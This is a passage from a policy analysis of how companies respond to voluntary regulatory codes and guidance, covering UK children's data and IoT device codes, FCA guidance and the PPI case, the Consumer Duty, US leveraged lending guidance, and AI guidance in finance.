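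It is hard to tell how often the safe harbour has kept companies from doing more than the code recommends. The best evidence would be a firm that dropped a protection because the code did not mention it, or that rejected an improvement citing section 49. Ofcom's figures mostly record whether services have reached the recommended standard, so they cannot show how many would have exceeded it without the safe harbour. The 26 popular pornography sites with no checks and no block still fall short of the minimum, which is the more urgent problem.

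The criticism is strongest for large platforms that already comply. In *Online Safety in 2025* (2025), Ofcom told the industry to move from initial compliance to "meaningful, measurable improvements" during 2026. A company that uses all the relevant measures is free to ignore that request until Ofcom adds the improvements to a code.

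## Two earlier British codes: children's data and connected devices

Ofcom's codes have been enforceable only since 2025, too short a time to see whether firms sustain the changes they make. Two other British codes have longer records, and firms appear to have responded to them very differently. The Information Commissioner's code on children's data gave online services until September 2021 to conform, and that summer Instagram, YouTube and TikTok all announced more private settings for teenagers. The government's 2018 code for internet-connected devices asked manufacturers, among other things, to provide a public way to report security flaws. Providing one costs little, yet in 2025 about three in five manufacturers still had not done so.

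### The children's code

Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's rights online, introduced a clause in the Data Protection Act 2018 that required an Age Appropriate Design Code (Wood, 2024, *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a draft in April 2019 and the final text in January 2020.

The code contains 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use, including services meant for adults. By default, privacy settings should be high and location tracking and profiling should be off, unless the service can show a compelling reason otherwise. Services should not nudge children into giving up privacy. A service that does not want to check ages can give every user the same protection.

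The code came into force on September 2, 2020, and services then had 12 months to conform, according to the ICO's *Penalty Notice to MediaLab.AI, Inc* (2026). By the strict definition, though, it had no enforcement gap, because it explains how to meet existing duties in data protection law. The ICO had been able to fine companies for breaching those duties since May 2018, almost a year before the draft. Firms could see from the draft how the ICO interpreted the law, and the transition period gave them time to adjust to that interpretation while the duties continued to apply.

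### What the platforms changed in 2021

These are the main changes that the three services announced in 2021. The summer announcements all came within about six weeks of the deadline.

| Service | Month | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | January | Accounts of 13- to 15-year-olds private by default; tighter limits on who can comment on, download or reuse their videos |
| Instagram | July | New accounts of under-16s private by default (under-18s in some countries); suspicious accounts kept away from teenagers; adverts to under-18s targeted only by age, gender and location |
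| YouTube | August | Uploads by 13- to 17-year-olds private by default; autoplay off; reminders to take a break and go to bed on |
| TikTok | August | Direct messages off by default for new users aged 16 and 17; under-16s choose who can see a video when they publish it |

Google, which owns YouTube, also turned off location history for all under-18s and removed the option to turn it back on. In August, Instagram began asking existing users for their birthday.

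The summer changes look like preparation for a deadline, like the age checks that pornography sites switched on in July 2025. TikTok's January changes are a better candidate for early compliance, because they came almost eight months before the ICO expected anyone to conform. Theo Bertram, a TikTok executive, told a parliamentary committee in September 2020 that the code was "already changing our business operations". But the ICO had also been investigating TikTok's handling of children's data since 2019, so the company had a reason to tighten its settings even without the code.

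### How much of this the code caused

Wood's study is the main attempt to measure the response. Wood searched the websites of Meta (which owns Instagram and Facebook), Google, TikTok and Snap for changes to children's privacy or safety announced between 2017 and early 2024, and found 128. Meta announced 61, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11. The busiest year was 2021, with 42 changes.

The type of change is more informative than the total. Wood separated changes to defaults, which protect children automatically, from tools such as parental controls, which somebody has to find and switch on. Only 12 of the 63 changes to defaults came before 2021, and 25 came in that year. Wood also places 21 changes in the summer and early autumn of 2021. The code asked for high-privacy defaults, so both the content and the timing of the changes are consistent with its influence.

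However, none of the announcements mentioned the code. Five cited European laws, and the rest cited no legislation. Wood therefore infers the cause from the timing and nature of each change, and acknowledges that some changes cannot be linked to a single law with certainty. Other pressures were also growing. In May 2021, for example, 44 American attorneys general urged Facebook to abandon a planned version of Instagram for children under 13.

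The counting method also exaggerates the peak, because an announcement containing several changes counts several times. Seven of the 25 default changes in 2021 come from one TikTok announcement in January. Snap faced the same deadline but does not fit the pattern. Its busiest year was 2023, when European and British online safety laws were arriving. It may have had less to change in 2021, or may have announced less.

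There was no exempt group of companies to compare with these four. Comparing countries doesn't help much either, because Instagram and others applied many of the changes well beyond Britain. Poki, a smaller company whose free gaming site has more than 60 million users worldwide, provides cleaner evidence. It stopped tracking children by default and replaced targeted adverts, but only for users in the UK. It made these changes after eight months of discussions with 5Rights, the campaign group that Kidron chairs, which had shown it evidence that it was not following the code. If Poki had been responding to anything other than the code, it would have had little reason to limit the changes to the UK.

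Executives credited the code more readily when legislators questioned them. In 2021, a Snap vice president told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had complied with it, and a TikTok executive said that TikTok had voluntarily adopted much of it in the United States. Yet both companies, along with Meta and Google, were paying members of NetChoice, a trade association that sued to block a Californian law modelled on the British code.

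Wood, who was deputy commissioner at the ICO until 2022, oversaw the code's development and so is not a neutral observer. 5Rights also funds the research centre that published the study. But the study lists every change with a link to the company's announcement, so others can check it. The code probably explains why so many new defaults arrived in the summer of 2021, but nobody can say how many of the 42 changes would have happened anyway.

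The emphasis on defaults did not last. Wood's second study recorded 108 changes across 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026 (summarised in the 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives*, 2026). At the four largest companies, tools such as parental controls had overtaken defaults as the most common type of change, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). Families seldom use these tools. Snap told the Senate that about 400,000 of its 60 million users under 18 had parental controls, which is less than 1%.

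This could mean that the companies have lost interest in stronger measures, or that they had already changed the defaults that were easiest to change. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, raises the second possibility but still thinks the shift dilutes the code, because companies are now putting effort into measures that are easy to announce and hard to verify. Posos Devrani also objects to treating a count of changes as evidence that children are safer. The same objection applies to the 2021 figures, which show that companies changed their products, the question here, but are very weak evidence about harm.

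### The first fines

The ICO started with supervision. By the spring of 2024, it had written to 55 companies, carried out 11 audits and assessed 44 companies, but Wood found that it had not yet taken formal action related to the code.

The ICO's largest early case on children's data did not depend on the code. In April 2023, the ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million for its treatment of children under 13. The penalty notice covered May 2018 to July 2020, before the code came into force. TikTok argued that the ICO had no power to issue the fine, but a tribunal rejected that argument in 2025, according to the ICO (2025). TikTok won permission to appeal but dropped the appeal in September 2026 and agreed to pay, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026).

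The fines for later conduct came in February 2026, more than four years after the transition ended. The smaller one, of £247,590, was against MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur. The penalty notice describes how slowly the case developed:

- In May 2021, the ICO assessed which kinds of service posed the greatest risk to children under the code. Imgur attracted its attention during this work.
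- In August 2024, it wrote to MediaLab about the absence of any age checks on Imgur.
- In December 2024, it opened an investigation.
- In September 2025, it proposed a fine of £393,000, and Imgur blocked British users later that month.

The code helped the ICO choose whom to investigate. If a service did not meet the code's standards, the ICO took this as a sign that the service might not be able to show that it complied with the law. The ICO fined MediaLab for breaching the law itself, by using the data of children under 13 without a lawful basis and failing to assess the risks to children.

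Nineteen days later, the ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million on similar grounds. According to the ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures* (2026), Reddit's terms barred children under 13, but it had no means of checking ages until July 2025 and had not assessed the risks to children before January 2025. Reddit withdrew its appeal in December 2026 and must pay in full (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*), though it still disagrees with the decision (Smalley, 2026, *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*).

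Reddit, a large and well-known company, therefore went almost four years past the deadline without age checks, while Instagram and TikTok were rewriting their settings. It introduced checks in the same month that Ofcom's children's code took effect and the ICO sent Reddit its provisional findings. Either event could have prompted the change.

### The device code and the law that followed

Consumer devices such as cameras, doorbells, toys and speakers now often connect to the internet, and many are easy to hack. The British government published a draft code of practice for their manufacturers in March 2018 and a final version in October. The final version had 13 guidelines, and the government gave priority to three: do not use default passwords, provide a way to report security flaws, and keep software updated.

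The code for connected devices was voluntary. Unlike the children's code, it set no date for conforming, and no regulator could fine a manufacturer for breaching it, because its duties were not yet law. The government took it to ETSI, a European standards body, which turned it into a technical specification in February 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Singapore and Finland used the standard in their security labels for devices, so the code had influence abroad before it became binding in Britain.

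Parliament then passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022. Its detailed regulations followed in 2023 and took effect on April 29, 2024, according to DSIT's *Cyber Security of Consumer IoT*, which summarizes a government-commissioned survey of manufacturers. Britain became the first country to require makers of consumer devices to have a way to receive reports of flaws, according to the IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (2024). The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

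The enforcement gap had lasted just over six years. Only the three priority guidelines of the 13 became legal requirements then, and the third was weaker in law than in the code. The code recommended that manufacturers keep software updated, whereas the law requires them to state how long they will provide security updates. A manufacturer that adopted the whole code in 2018 did far more than the law eventually required, a risk one would expect from Leahey's figures on American rules.

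### Eight years of counting

The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, has published a yearly survey of one of the three priorities, vulnerability disclosure policies, which tell security researchers how to report a flaw and what the company will do about it. For the survey, the consultancy Copper Horse lists the manufacturers of the best-selling connected products at retailers around the world, then checks whether each has a public way to report flaws. The figures below come from *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026).

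| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws | Stage of the British rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Draft and final code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | ETSI technical specification |
| 2020 | 18.9% | European standard |
| 2021 | 21.6% | Bill introduced |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Act passed in December |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Detailed regulations made |
| 2024 | 35.6% | Law applies from April |
| 2025 | 40.5% | Law in force |

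The Foundation used the early results to argue for compulsory rules. In March 2020, IoT Alliance Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020) reported the Foundation's finding that 86.7% of 330 manufacturers had no reporting route, more than a year after the final code. By then the British government had announced that it would legislate.

These figures don't show whether the law sped up adoption. The share rose from 24.0% to 35.6% in the year the law took effect, the largest jump in the series, but the 2023 figure had fallen because Copper Horse greatly expanded its list that year, bringing in manufacturers with lower adoption. Between 2018 and 2022, the share rose by an average of 4.35 percentage points a year. Extending that line gives 35.8% for 2024 and 40.2% for 2025, almost exactly what Copper Horse found. The law may have made no difference to the trend,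 or it may have offset the effect of adding manufacturers with lower adoption.

The law's influence is clearer in the share of manufacturers that have both a policy for receiving security reports and a timetable for responding to them. That share more than doubled in 2024, to about 21%, and reached 27.7% in 2025. The British rules require both, because a manufacturer must say where to send a report, when it will acknowledge the report and when it will provide updates. Some of the new policies name the Act or appear in the legal section of the company's website, which suggests that those companies wrote them at least partly to comply with the law.

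The survey is global, and some of the 59.5% of manufacturers without a policy are not breaking British law because they do not sell in Britain. To measure more closely what shoppers encounter, Panesar and colleagues looked up the makers of up to 15 popular connected products at each of several large retailers. In 2025, 86% of those manufacturers at British retailers had a policy, up from 73% a year earlier. Currys, John Lewis and Argos all scored 15 out of 15, while Amazon's British site scored nine. Retailers also have duties under the Act, which gives them a reason to drop suppliers that do not comply.

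American retailers improved more, from 45% to 78%, without an equivalent American law in force. Many brands sell in both countries and can use one web page for both, so the British law may have had some effect in America too. A change in method also explains part of the rise. At Walmart, the researchers checked 15 manufacturers instead of 29, and the number with a policy increased only from eight to 11.

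A published policy does not prove that anyone reads the reports. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. Edelman's warning about symbolic compliance applies, particularly where a manufacturer has added a page to satisfy a lawyer. David Rogers, who runs Copper Horse and co-wrote the survey, was also the main author of the 2018 code, but he had no obvious reason to make the code's uptake look so poor, and Copper Horse publishes the full dataset.

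### Why the responses differed

Some of the contrast comes from which companies the researchers studied. Wood looked at four of the largest technology companies, while Copper Horse looked at hundreds of device manufacturers. A survey of every online service that children use would have found many that ignored the children's code, as Imgur and Reddit did. In Wood's second study, 11 of the 70 platforms still relied on users to state their own age. Likewise, a study of the best-known device makers would have found high adoption.

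The cost of complying cannot explain the rest of the difference, because companies complied more with the children's code, which was the more expensive one to follow. A disclosure policy needs a web page, an address and someone to deal with the reports. Private accounts and limits on targeted advertising can reduce the attention a platform gets and the revenue it earns. Wood cites a Harvard-led estimate that six platforms earned nearly $11 billion from advertising to American minors in 2022.

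A fixed deadline seems to have influenced when companies acted. The large platforms' announcements clustered in the weeks before September 2021, whereas device makers, which had no deadline for most of the period, adopted policies gradually. But most of the device makers on Copper Horse's list still had no policy more than a year after they got a deadline in April 2024, so a deadline alone apparently has little effect on companies that do not expect anyone to check.

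The effect of the power to fine is hard to separate from the effect of the deadline, because the children's code had both from the start and the device code had neither until 2024. The ICO showed that it was prepared to use its power when it fined TikTok for conduct before the code. But Reddit could also be fined and did not introduce age checks, perhaps because the ICO had fined nobody for conduct after the deadline. Device makers that ignore the Act may also expect not to be fined.

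Company size has the strongest support, because it can be tested among device makers that face the same law. Adoption was far higher among the popular brands on British shelves than across the full list. Of the 68 manufacturers that Copper Horse added in 2025, only 24% had a policy. Seven of the eight television makers had one, compared with about a quarter of lighting companies. Consumer Reports' American survey, *Who Ya' Gonna Call?*, similarly found that only 28% of 75 makers of popular devices lacked an easily discoverable way to report flaws. Unlike a small seller that may not exist next year, large companies have compliance staff and expect to deal with regulators for years, two of the reasons Parrillo gives for following guidance.

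The effect of public visibility is harder to judge because the best-known brands are usually also large. Parents and journalists can see whether a teenager's account is private, while few shoppers have ever looked for a disclosure policy. But 44 of the 48 business-device makers that Copper Horse tracked had one, although the public rarely sees their products and the consumer law does not cover them. Business customers can ask about security before they buy. This suggests that firms respond less to fame than to someone who checks their practices and can cause them trouble, whether a corporate buyer, a retailer or, in Poki's case, a campaign group.

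Size and outside scrutiny therefore explain more of the difference than the deadline or the fines do, though two codes are too few to be sure. Copper Horse estimates that at the 2025 rate, every manufacturer will have a policy by about 2040. It expects the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to bring that date forward, because some of its reporting requirements begin in 2026 and apply across a much larger market.

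### A code for the security of AI

The British government has since taken the same route with AI, publishing a draft code on AI cyber security in May 2024 and the final *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Like the device code, it is voluntary and has 13 principles. These cover an AI system from design to disposal. Under them, developers should consider likely attacks, protect their data and models, test before release and monitor the system afterwards. The code deals with attackers who might corrupt a system's training data or manipulate it with hidden instructions, and does not try to cover every danger an AI system might pose.

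The government planned from the start to base an international standard on the code. ETSI issued a technical specification in spring 2025 and had published a European standard, EN 304 223, by January 2026. The European standard came about 12 months after the final code, compared with 20 months for the device code.

The next step would be a statute, but the government published the AI code without one to enforce it and set no deadline for developers to conform. If Parliament took as long as it did with connected devices, penalties would become possible in the summer of 2030. AI companies release new models every few months, so a developer could release many more before then.

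Little is known about how many developers follow the code. Much of it concerns internal work, such as how a company tracks its data or restricts access to its models, which outsiders cannot check from a website. They can count how many developers publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, as the code asks, which is the same measure Copper Horse has tracked since 2018. But large AI developers sell to businesses that ask about security, and many already had such policies before the code, so a high count would be weak evidence that the code had changed anything.

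## Financial guidance in Britain and the United States

Regulators can overlook a small maker of smart light bulbs more easily than a bank or an insurer. Banks and insurers need permission to operate, the largest deal with supervisors all year, and their customers can complain to an ombudsman. One would therefore expect guidance to influence them more than the device code influenced manufacturers, although neither is binding. But in the best-measured case, American regulators asked banks to be more careful about lending to heavily indebted companies, and the large banks cut back only after a clarification some 20 months later.

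### The status of FCA guidance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British banks, insurers, lenders and investment firms treat their customers. Section 139A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the FCA give any information and advice it considers appropriate about its rules and about specified parts of the Act. The same chapter, *Guidance* (2024), defines guidance to include recommendations to regulated firms in general or to one class of them. The FCA normally has to consult before it gives firms general guidance on its rules, but it can skip consultation if the delay would harm consumers.

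The FCA can fine a firm for breaking a rule, but not for departing from guidance alone. It does not presume that a firm that departs from guidance has broken the rule. In a February 2025 version of its enforcement guide, the FCA said that guidance illustrates ways to comply with a rule, but not the only ways. It gave the same status to its case studies of good and bad practice, its speeches and its letters to chief executives.

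A firm that follows guidance gets some protection, because the FCA's policy is not to take action over conduct that was in line with guidance current at the time. This is similar to the safe harbour that Parliament wrote into statute for Ofcom's codes, but weaker, because the FCA's policy covers only the FCA's own decisions. Guidance represents the FCA's views and does not bind the courts, according to *PERG 1.3 Status of guidance* (2013). A customer could therefore sue a firm for breaking a rule and win, even if the firm had followed the guidance on that rule. Draft guidance, like a draft Ofcom code, offers no protection.

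Firms have several reasons to treat guidance as close to binding, even though they formally have a good deal of freedom to depart from it. One of the main ones is the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides customers' complaints according to what is fair and reasonable. It has to take the regulator's guidance into account, along with the law, the rules and good industry practice. If the customer accepts an award, the firm must pay it. A bank that departs from guidance in the same way for a million customers could lose a very large number of complaints even if the FCA never opens a case.

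Executives also have their own reason to follow the guidance. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named managers personally answerable for their part of the business, and the FCA can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Following the guidance gives a manager an obvious defence, while a manager who chose another method has to show that it was reasonable, perhaps years later and after customers have lost money. Departing from the guidance might save the firm money, but the manager carries much of the risk.

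These pressures add to the ones Parrillo found in American agencies, such as the need for a permanent supervisor's goodwill. Firms that depart from FCA guidance anyway have little reason to announce it, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

### The banks' challenge over payment protection insurance

British banks tested the force of principles and guidance in court in 2011, with billions of pounds at stake. Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's repayments after illness or redundancy. Banks had sold millions of policies, many to people who did not know they had bought one or could never have claimed successfully.

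In August 2010, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which the FCA replaced in 2013, published a policy statement on how firms should assess the resulting complaints and compensate customers. The statement combined guidance with amendments to the FSA's handbook rules, according to the Law Gazette's law report *Financial Services Authority*. The FSA also published an open letter listing common failings in past sales. The British Bankers' Association, acting for several high street banks, asked the High Court to strike the measures down.

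The dispute was mainly about the FSA's Principles for Businesses. These were short, general rules, one of which required firms to treat customers fairly. The FSA also had detailed rules on selling insurance, and it told firms to consider both when they decided whether a customer deserved compensation. The banks argued that the FSA and the ombudsman had exceeded their powers by using the principles to set standards for sales and complaints, as Insurance Age's *Banks lose PPI legal challenge* reported. They gave three main reasons:

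- Customers could not sue a firm for breaching a principle, so a breach should not oblige the firm to compensate them.
- The FSA had written detailed rules on these sales, and it could not use the principles to add further obligations on the same subject.
- Parliament had created a separate procedure for reviewing past business across a whole industry, and the FSA should have used it.

According to the Solicitors Journal's *consumer* update, the banks were in effect asking for a stricter reading of how the FSA could regulate. Their complaint about predictability was reasonable, because a bank that had checked its sales process against every detailed rule in 2005 could learn in 2010 that the regulator considered the same process unfair. Brito made a similar complaint about agency threats.

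In the High Court case *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (2011), Mr Justice Ouseley ruled against the banks on every ground. He held that the principles were binding rules that firms had to follow at all times, and that the detailed rules added to them without replacing them. Although customers could not sue over a principle, the ombudsman could still consider it when deciding what was fair. The separate procedure was an additional option for the FSA, but it was cumbersome and did not cover breaches of the principles.

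The FSA won because its guidance described what firms already owed under binding principles. The court did not make guidance itself binding, and without an underlying duty a regulator would have had a much weaker case. But the principles were general enough to support a great deal of guidance. After the ruling, a firm could not safely reject guidance on the grounds that no detailed rule required the same thing.

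The banks did not appeal. The FSA welcomed their decision and told them to proceed with handling complaints. There had been more than 1.5 million, and many banks had put them on hold during the case, so the challenge delayed compensation for months even though it failed. A few months' delay and a modest chance of winning were probably worth the legal fees to a bank that expected to pay out billions.

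Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) gives the estimated cost of the measures to the industry as £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion. That estimate was far too low. Lloyds alone set aside £3.2 billion in May 2011, and by the end of 2019 firms had paid customers more than £38 billion. The guidance was not the only cause of these payments. A later Supreme Court ruling on hidden commissions created new grounds for complaint, and an FCA advertising campaign prompted many people to claim before a final deadline.

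### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty, the FCA's largest recent reform of how firms treat customers, combined binding rules with guidance from the start. Its central principle requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, as Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* explains. Three general rules support this principle by requiring firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More specific rules cover product design, price, communication and customer support. The FCA published more than 100 pages of guidance explaining how it interprets the principle and the rules.

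| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | First consultation, on the general idea |
| December 2021 | Draft rules and draft guidance |
| July 2022 | Final rules and guidance |
| End of October 2022 | Boards should have approved a plan for complying |
| End of April 2023 | Firms that design products should have reviewed them |
| July 31, 2023 | Duty applies to products still on sale |
| July 31, 2024 | Duty applies to older products no longer on sale |

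The enforcement gap lasted almost 20 months from the publication of the draft rules, a little longer than for Ofcom's first codes. Firms used part of that time to get the proposals changed. The FCA first proposed that the Duty apply from the end of April 2023, nine months after the final text. After firms said this was too soon, the FCA gave them another three months, plus a further year for older products. In its first consultation, the FCA had also asked whether customers should be able to sue over breaches of the Duty. Many firms objected, and the FCA left a right to sue out of the draft rules. Both decisions favoured the industry, unlike the revisions that Ofcom chose to publicise.

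The deadline for board plans is the most unusual feature of the timetable. The FCA told firms that their boards should have approved a plan by October 2022, although it could not yet fine anyone under the Duty. It added that it might ask to see the plan and evidence that directors had challenged it. A firm that meant to wait until the following summer therefore had to produce a document that would reveal this to its supervisor nine months in advance. Ofcom's children's code had no equivalent step.

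The FCA examined some of the larger firms' plans for meeting the Duty and published its findings in January 2023. Many firms had understood what the Duty required and had started extensive work. Others were behind, and the FCA thought they might not be ready in time. Some firms had considered the requirements only superficially or were overconfident that their existing policies would be good enough. The FCA also wanted firms to work together faster, because a firm that sells another firm's product often needs information from that firm to judge whether the price is fair.

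The FCA supervised these firms most closely, so the rest of the industry was probably less prepared. Plans also show only what firms intended to do, and fewer sources record what they had changed by July 2023. One clear case is St James's Place, a large wealth manager, which announced days before the Duty took effect that it would reduce charges for some long-standing customers. Its share price fell sharply. The company linked the change to the Duty, and it probably would not have given up that income then without the deadline.

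Savings providers adapted much less before the Duty took effect. The FCA reported on the day it took effect that, between January 2022 and May 2023, nine of the biggest providers had passed on an average of only 28% of the rise in the Bank of England's interest rate to easy-access savers. The average for fixed-term and notice accounts was 51%. The Duty does not require banks to pass on the whole rise, and a low rate on an account with other benefits may still be fair value. But these providers had known since July 2022 that they would have to justify their prices, and they seem to have been slower to give up profitable pricing than to set up committees and work programmes. The FCA then told the providers with the lowest rates to explain by the end of August how those rates offered fair value.

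The Duty is good evidence that financial firms prepare seriously for a fixed date. It is weaker evidence of how they respond to guidance, because the binding rules and the guidance arrived together and firms prepared for both.

### US guidance on leveraged lending

In 2013, American bank regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans without making a new rule. Leveraged loans go to companies that already have a lot of debt, often because a private equity firm has borrowed heavily to buy them. A bank usually arranges a leveraged loan and then sells most of it to investors, so it may earn a fee on a loan it would not want to keep.

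The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) published draft guidance in March 2012 and the final version a year later. The regulators wanted banks to check that a borrower could repay all its senior secured debt, or half its total debt, within five to seven years. They also warned that total debt above six times a company's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation raised concerns in most industries.

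A bank did not break any law by arranging a loan at seven times earnings, but its supervisors could already criticise or penalise unsafe lending. This case, like the children's code, therefore had no enforcement gap in the strict sense. The guidance indicated how supervisors would probably use those powers.

In *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) studied how lenders responded to the guidance. The case suits research because the guidance applied to banks but not to other lenders, and because supervisors watch the largest banks much more closely than small ones.

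The guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, which cut back only after the regulators issued important clarifications. The main one, a set of answers to frequently asked questions, came out in November 2014. The share of risky term loans made by regulated banks also fell noticeably only then. If researchers had stopped looking in the summer of 2014, they could reasonably have concluded that banks were ignoring the guidance.

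The clarification succeeded where the guidance had not, and the simplest explanation is that the guidance was ambiguous. A bank could read "raises concerns" as a warning to be careful with loans above six times earnings, or as a limit. The answers helped banks see which reading their supervisors meant.

Pressure from supervisors may have contributed just as much. The regulators published the answers on the same day as the results of their annual review of large shared loans, which criticised banks' leveraged lending. They had also been pressing individual banks in private. The timing therefore doesn't show how much of the change came from the answers and how much from supervisors telling banks that their loans were unacceptable. But both explanations imply that the original text had little effect until banks had good reason to think their supervisors would act on it. The banks under the closest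 supervision also responded most, which supports this conclusion.

Lending to indebted companies moved to non-bank lenders, which the guidance did not cover. Age checks had a similar effect on visits to pornography sites. In both cases, a regulator that counted only the firms following its text would have overestimated how much had changed.

It is less clear whether the move made the financial system more dangerous. Kim and colleagues did not find that non-banks had laxer lending policies than banks, but they found that non-banks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance their growing leveraged lending. A bank that had stopped lending to an indebted company might therefore have been lending to the company's new lender. The new lender's capital would absorb some of the losses, but some of the risk would have stayed in the banking system. In a shorter post for the New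 York Fed, *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?*, Kim, Plosser and Santos warned that policies aimed at risk across the whole banking system are more likely to provoke significant responses with unintended consequences.

Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency has to send a new rule to Congress before the rule can take effect, and Congress can vote to cancel it. The three agencies had not sent the guidance because they did not consider it a rule. In 2017, Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, whether the guidance was a rule, and that October the Office concluded that it was.

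The Office classed the guidance as a general statement of policy, which counts as a rule under the Act but does not bind anyone. Its opinion meant that the agencies had skipped a required step that would have given Congress a chance to reject the guidance. By then, the large banks had been lending less for almost three years in response to guidance that the agencies had never properly brought into effect.

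The guidance lost influence even though Congress did not vote to cancel it. In 2018 the agencies confirmed in a statement that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law and that they do not take enforcement action for departures from it. They made this position a regulation in 2021. The OCC and the FDIC withdrew the leveraged lending guidance in December 2025, calling it too restrictive and noting that lending had moved to non-banks. The Federal Reserve did not join them at the time.

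The episode complicates both Wu's and Brito's arguments. Wu values threats partly because agencies can withdraw them, but the OCC and the FDIC took more than twelve years to withdraw this guidance, and much of the lending had moved by then. Brito worries that firms suffer for a regulator's mistakes. The banks did lose business, but it remains unclear whether the guidance was a mistake, and nobody has measured how much safer it made them.

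### Guidance on AI in British finance

The FCA has chosen to regulate AI through its existing rules, mainly the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the FCA explained in a 2024 document how these rules apply to firms' use of AI. The 2011 judgment makes this approach easier to defend. If an insurer's model leads it to treat vulnerable customers badly, the FCA can say that the insurer has breached a general duty without having a detailed rule about models.

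The drawback is that firms have to work out for themselves what a general duty means for a new technology. A bank that wants an AI system to answer customers' questions about debt, for example, has to decide how often the system may be wrong, how closely staff should check its answers, and what the responsible manager needs to know about how it works. The Consumer Duty applies to all of these choices but does not settle any of them.

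The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises financial regulators, took up this problem in its January report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). The committee accused regulators of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potentially serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to firms' use of AI and how the rules on individual accountability apply when AI causes harm. It also wanted the FCA and the Bank of England to run stress tests for market shocks driven by AI, and the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud providers under direct supervision.

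The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label in April (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*). The FCA replied that its approach had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" because AI was changing so quickly (Computer Weekly, *Finance regulators to address AI risks*). It agreed to share examples of best practice instead.

The industry disagreed on whether it wanted more guidance. TheCityUK, a financial trade body, reported in its submission to an FCA review of AI, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, that some members saw value in illustrative, non-binding examples, while others wanted the FCA to clarify only clearly defined problems for which it had evidence. A cautious firm can use an example to persuade its lawyers to approve a project. A firm that has already built its own controls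 may worry that supervisors will start treating somebody else's example as the standard, which is a reasonable fear given how guidance works in this industry.

The submission was for the Mills Review, which the FCA had launched in January to consider AI's effects on retail finance. The review left the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, and the FCA planned to publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year.

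The FCA issued its guidance on October 19, about ten weeks before the Committee's deadline. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and keeping services running when technology fails, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. They include a warning about depending too heavily on AI providers, O'Hanlon reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026).

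The FCA has therefore met the deadline and addressed both of the Committee's subjects, but it is doubtful that it has published the comprehensive guidance the Committee wanted. The FCA calls the publication "good practice and areas for improvement", and examples can only cover the situations they describe. In an Investment Week opinion article, BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complained that the findings shed little light on what the FCA expects. Latham & Watkins, by contrast, treats the publication as guidance and advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Lawyers have an interest in recommending such exercises, but a compliance department that follows this advice will be treating the examples as a standard within weeks of publication.

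The FCA's 2025 enforcement guide classes case studies as non-binding, like other supporting material, but the FCA's policy of not acting against firms that did what it told them covers this material too. A firm that closely copies a good example should therefore have some protection, at least from the FCA. But it is hard for the firm to know whether its own system is similar enough. An example about a chatbot that explains savings accounts may not help a lender whose chatbot negotiates repayments.

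The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws its examples from supervision, discussions with industry, and schemes in which firms test AI with the regulator's help. Some of the practices that the FCA now recommends therefore began as firms' own solutions, which is the process Edelman described. The FCA has had a chance to see whether some of these solutions work, because it watched them being tested. But the firms that took part in those tests have had more influence on the emerging standard than the firms that waited, and the FCA did not have to publish a draft for the others to criticise.

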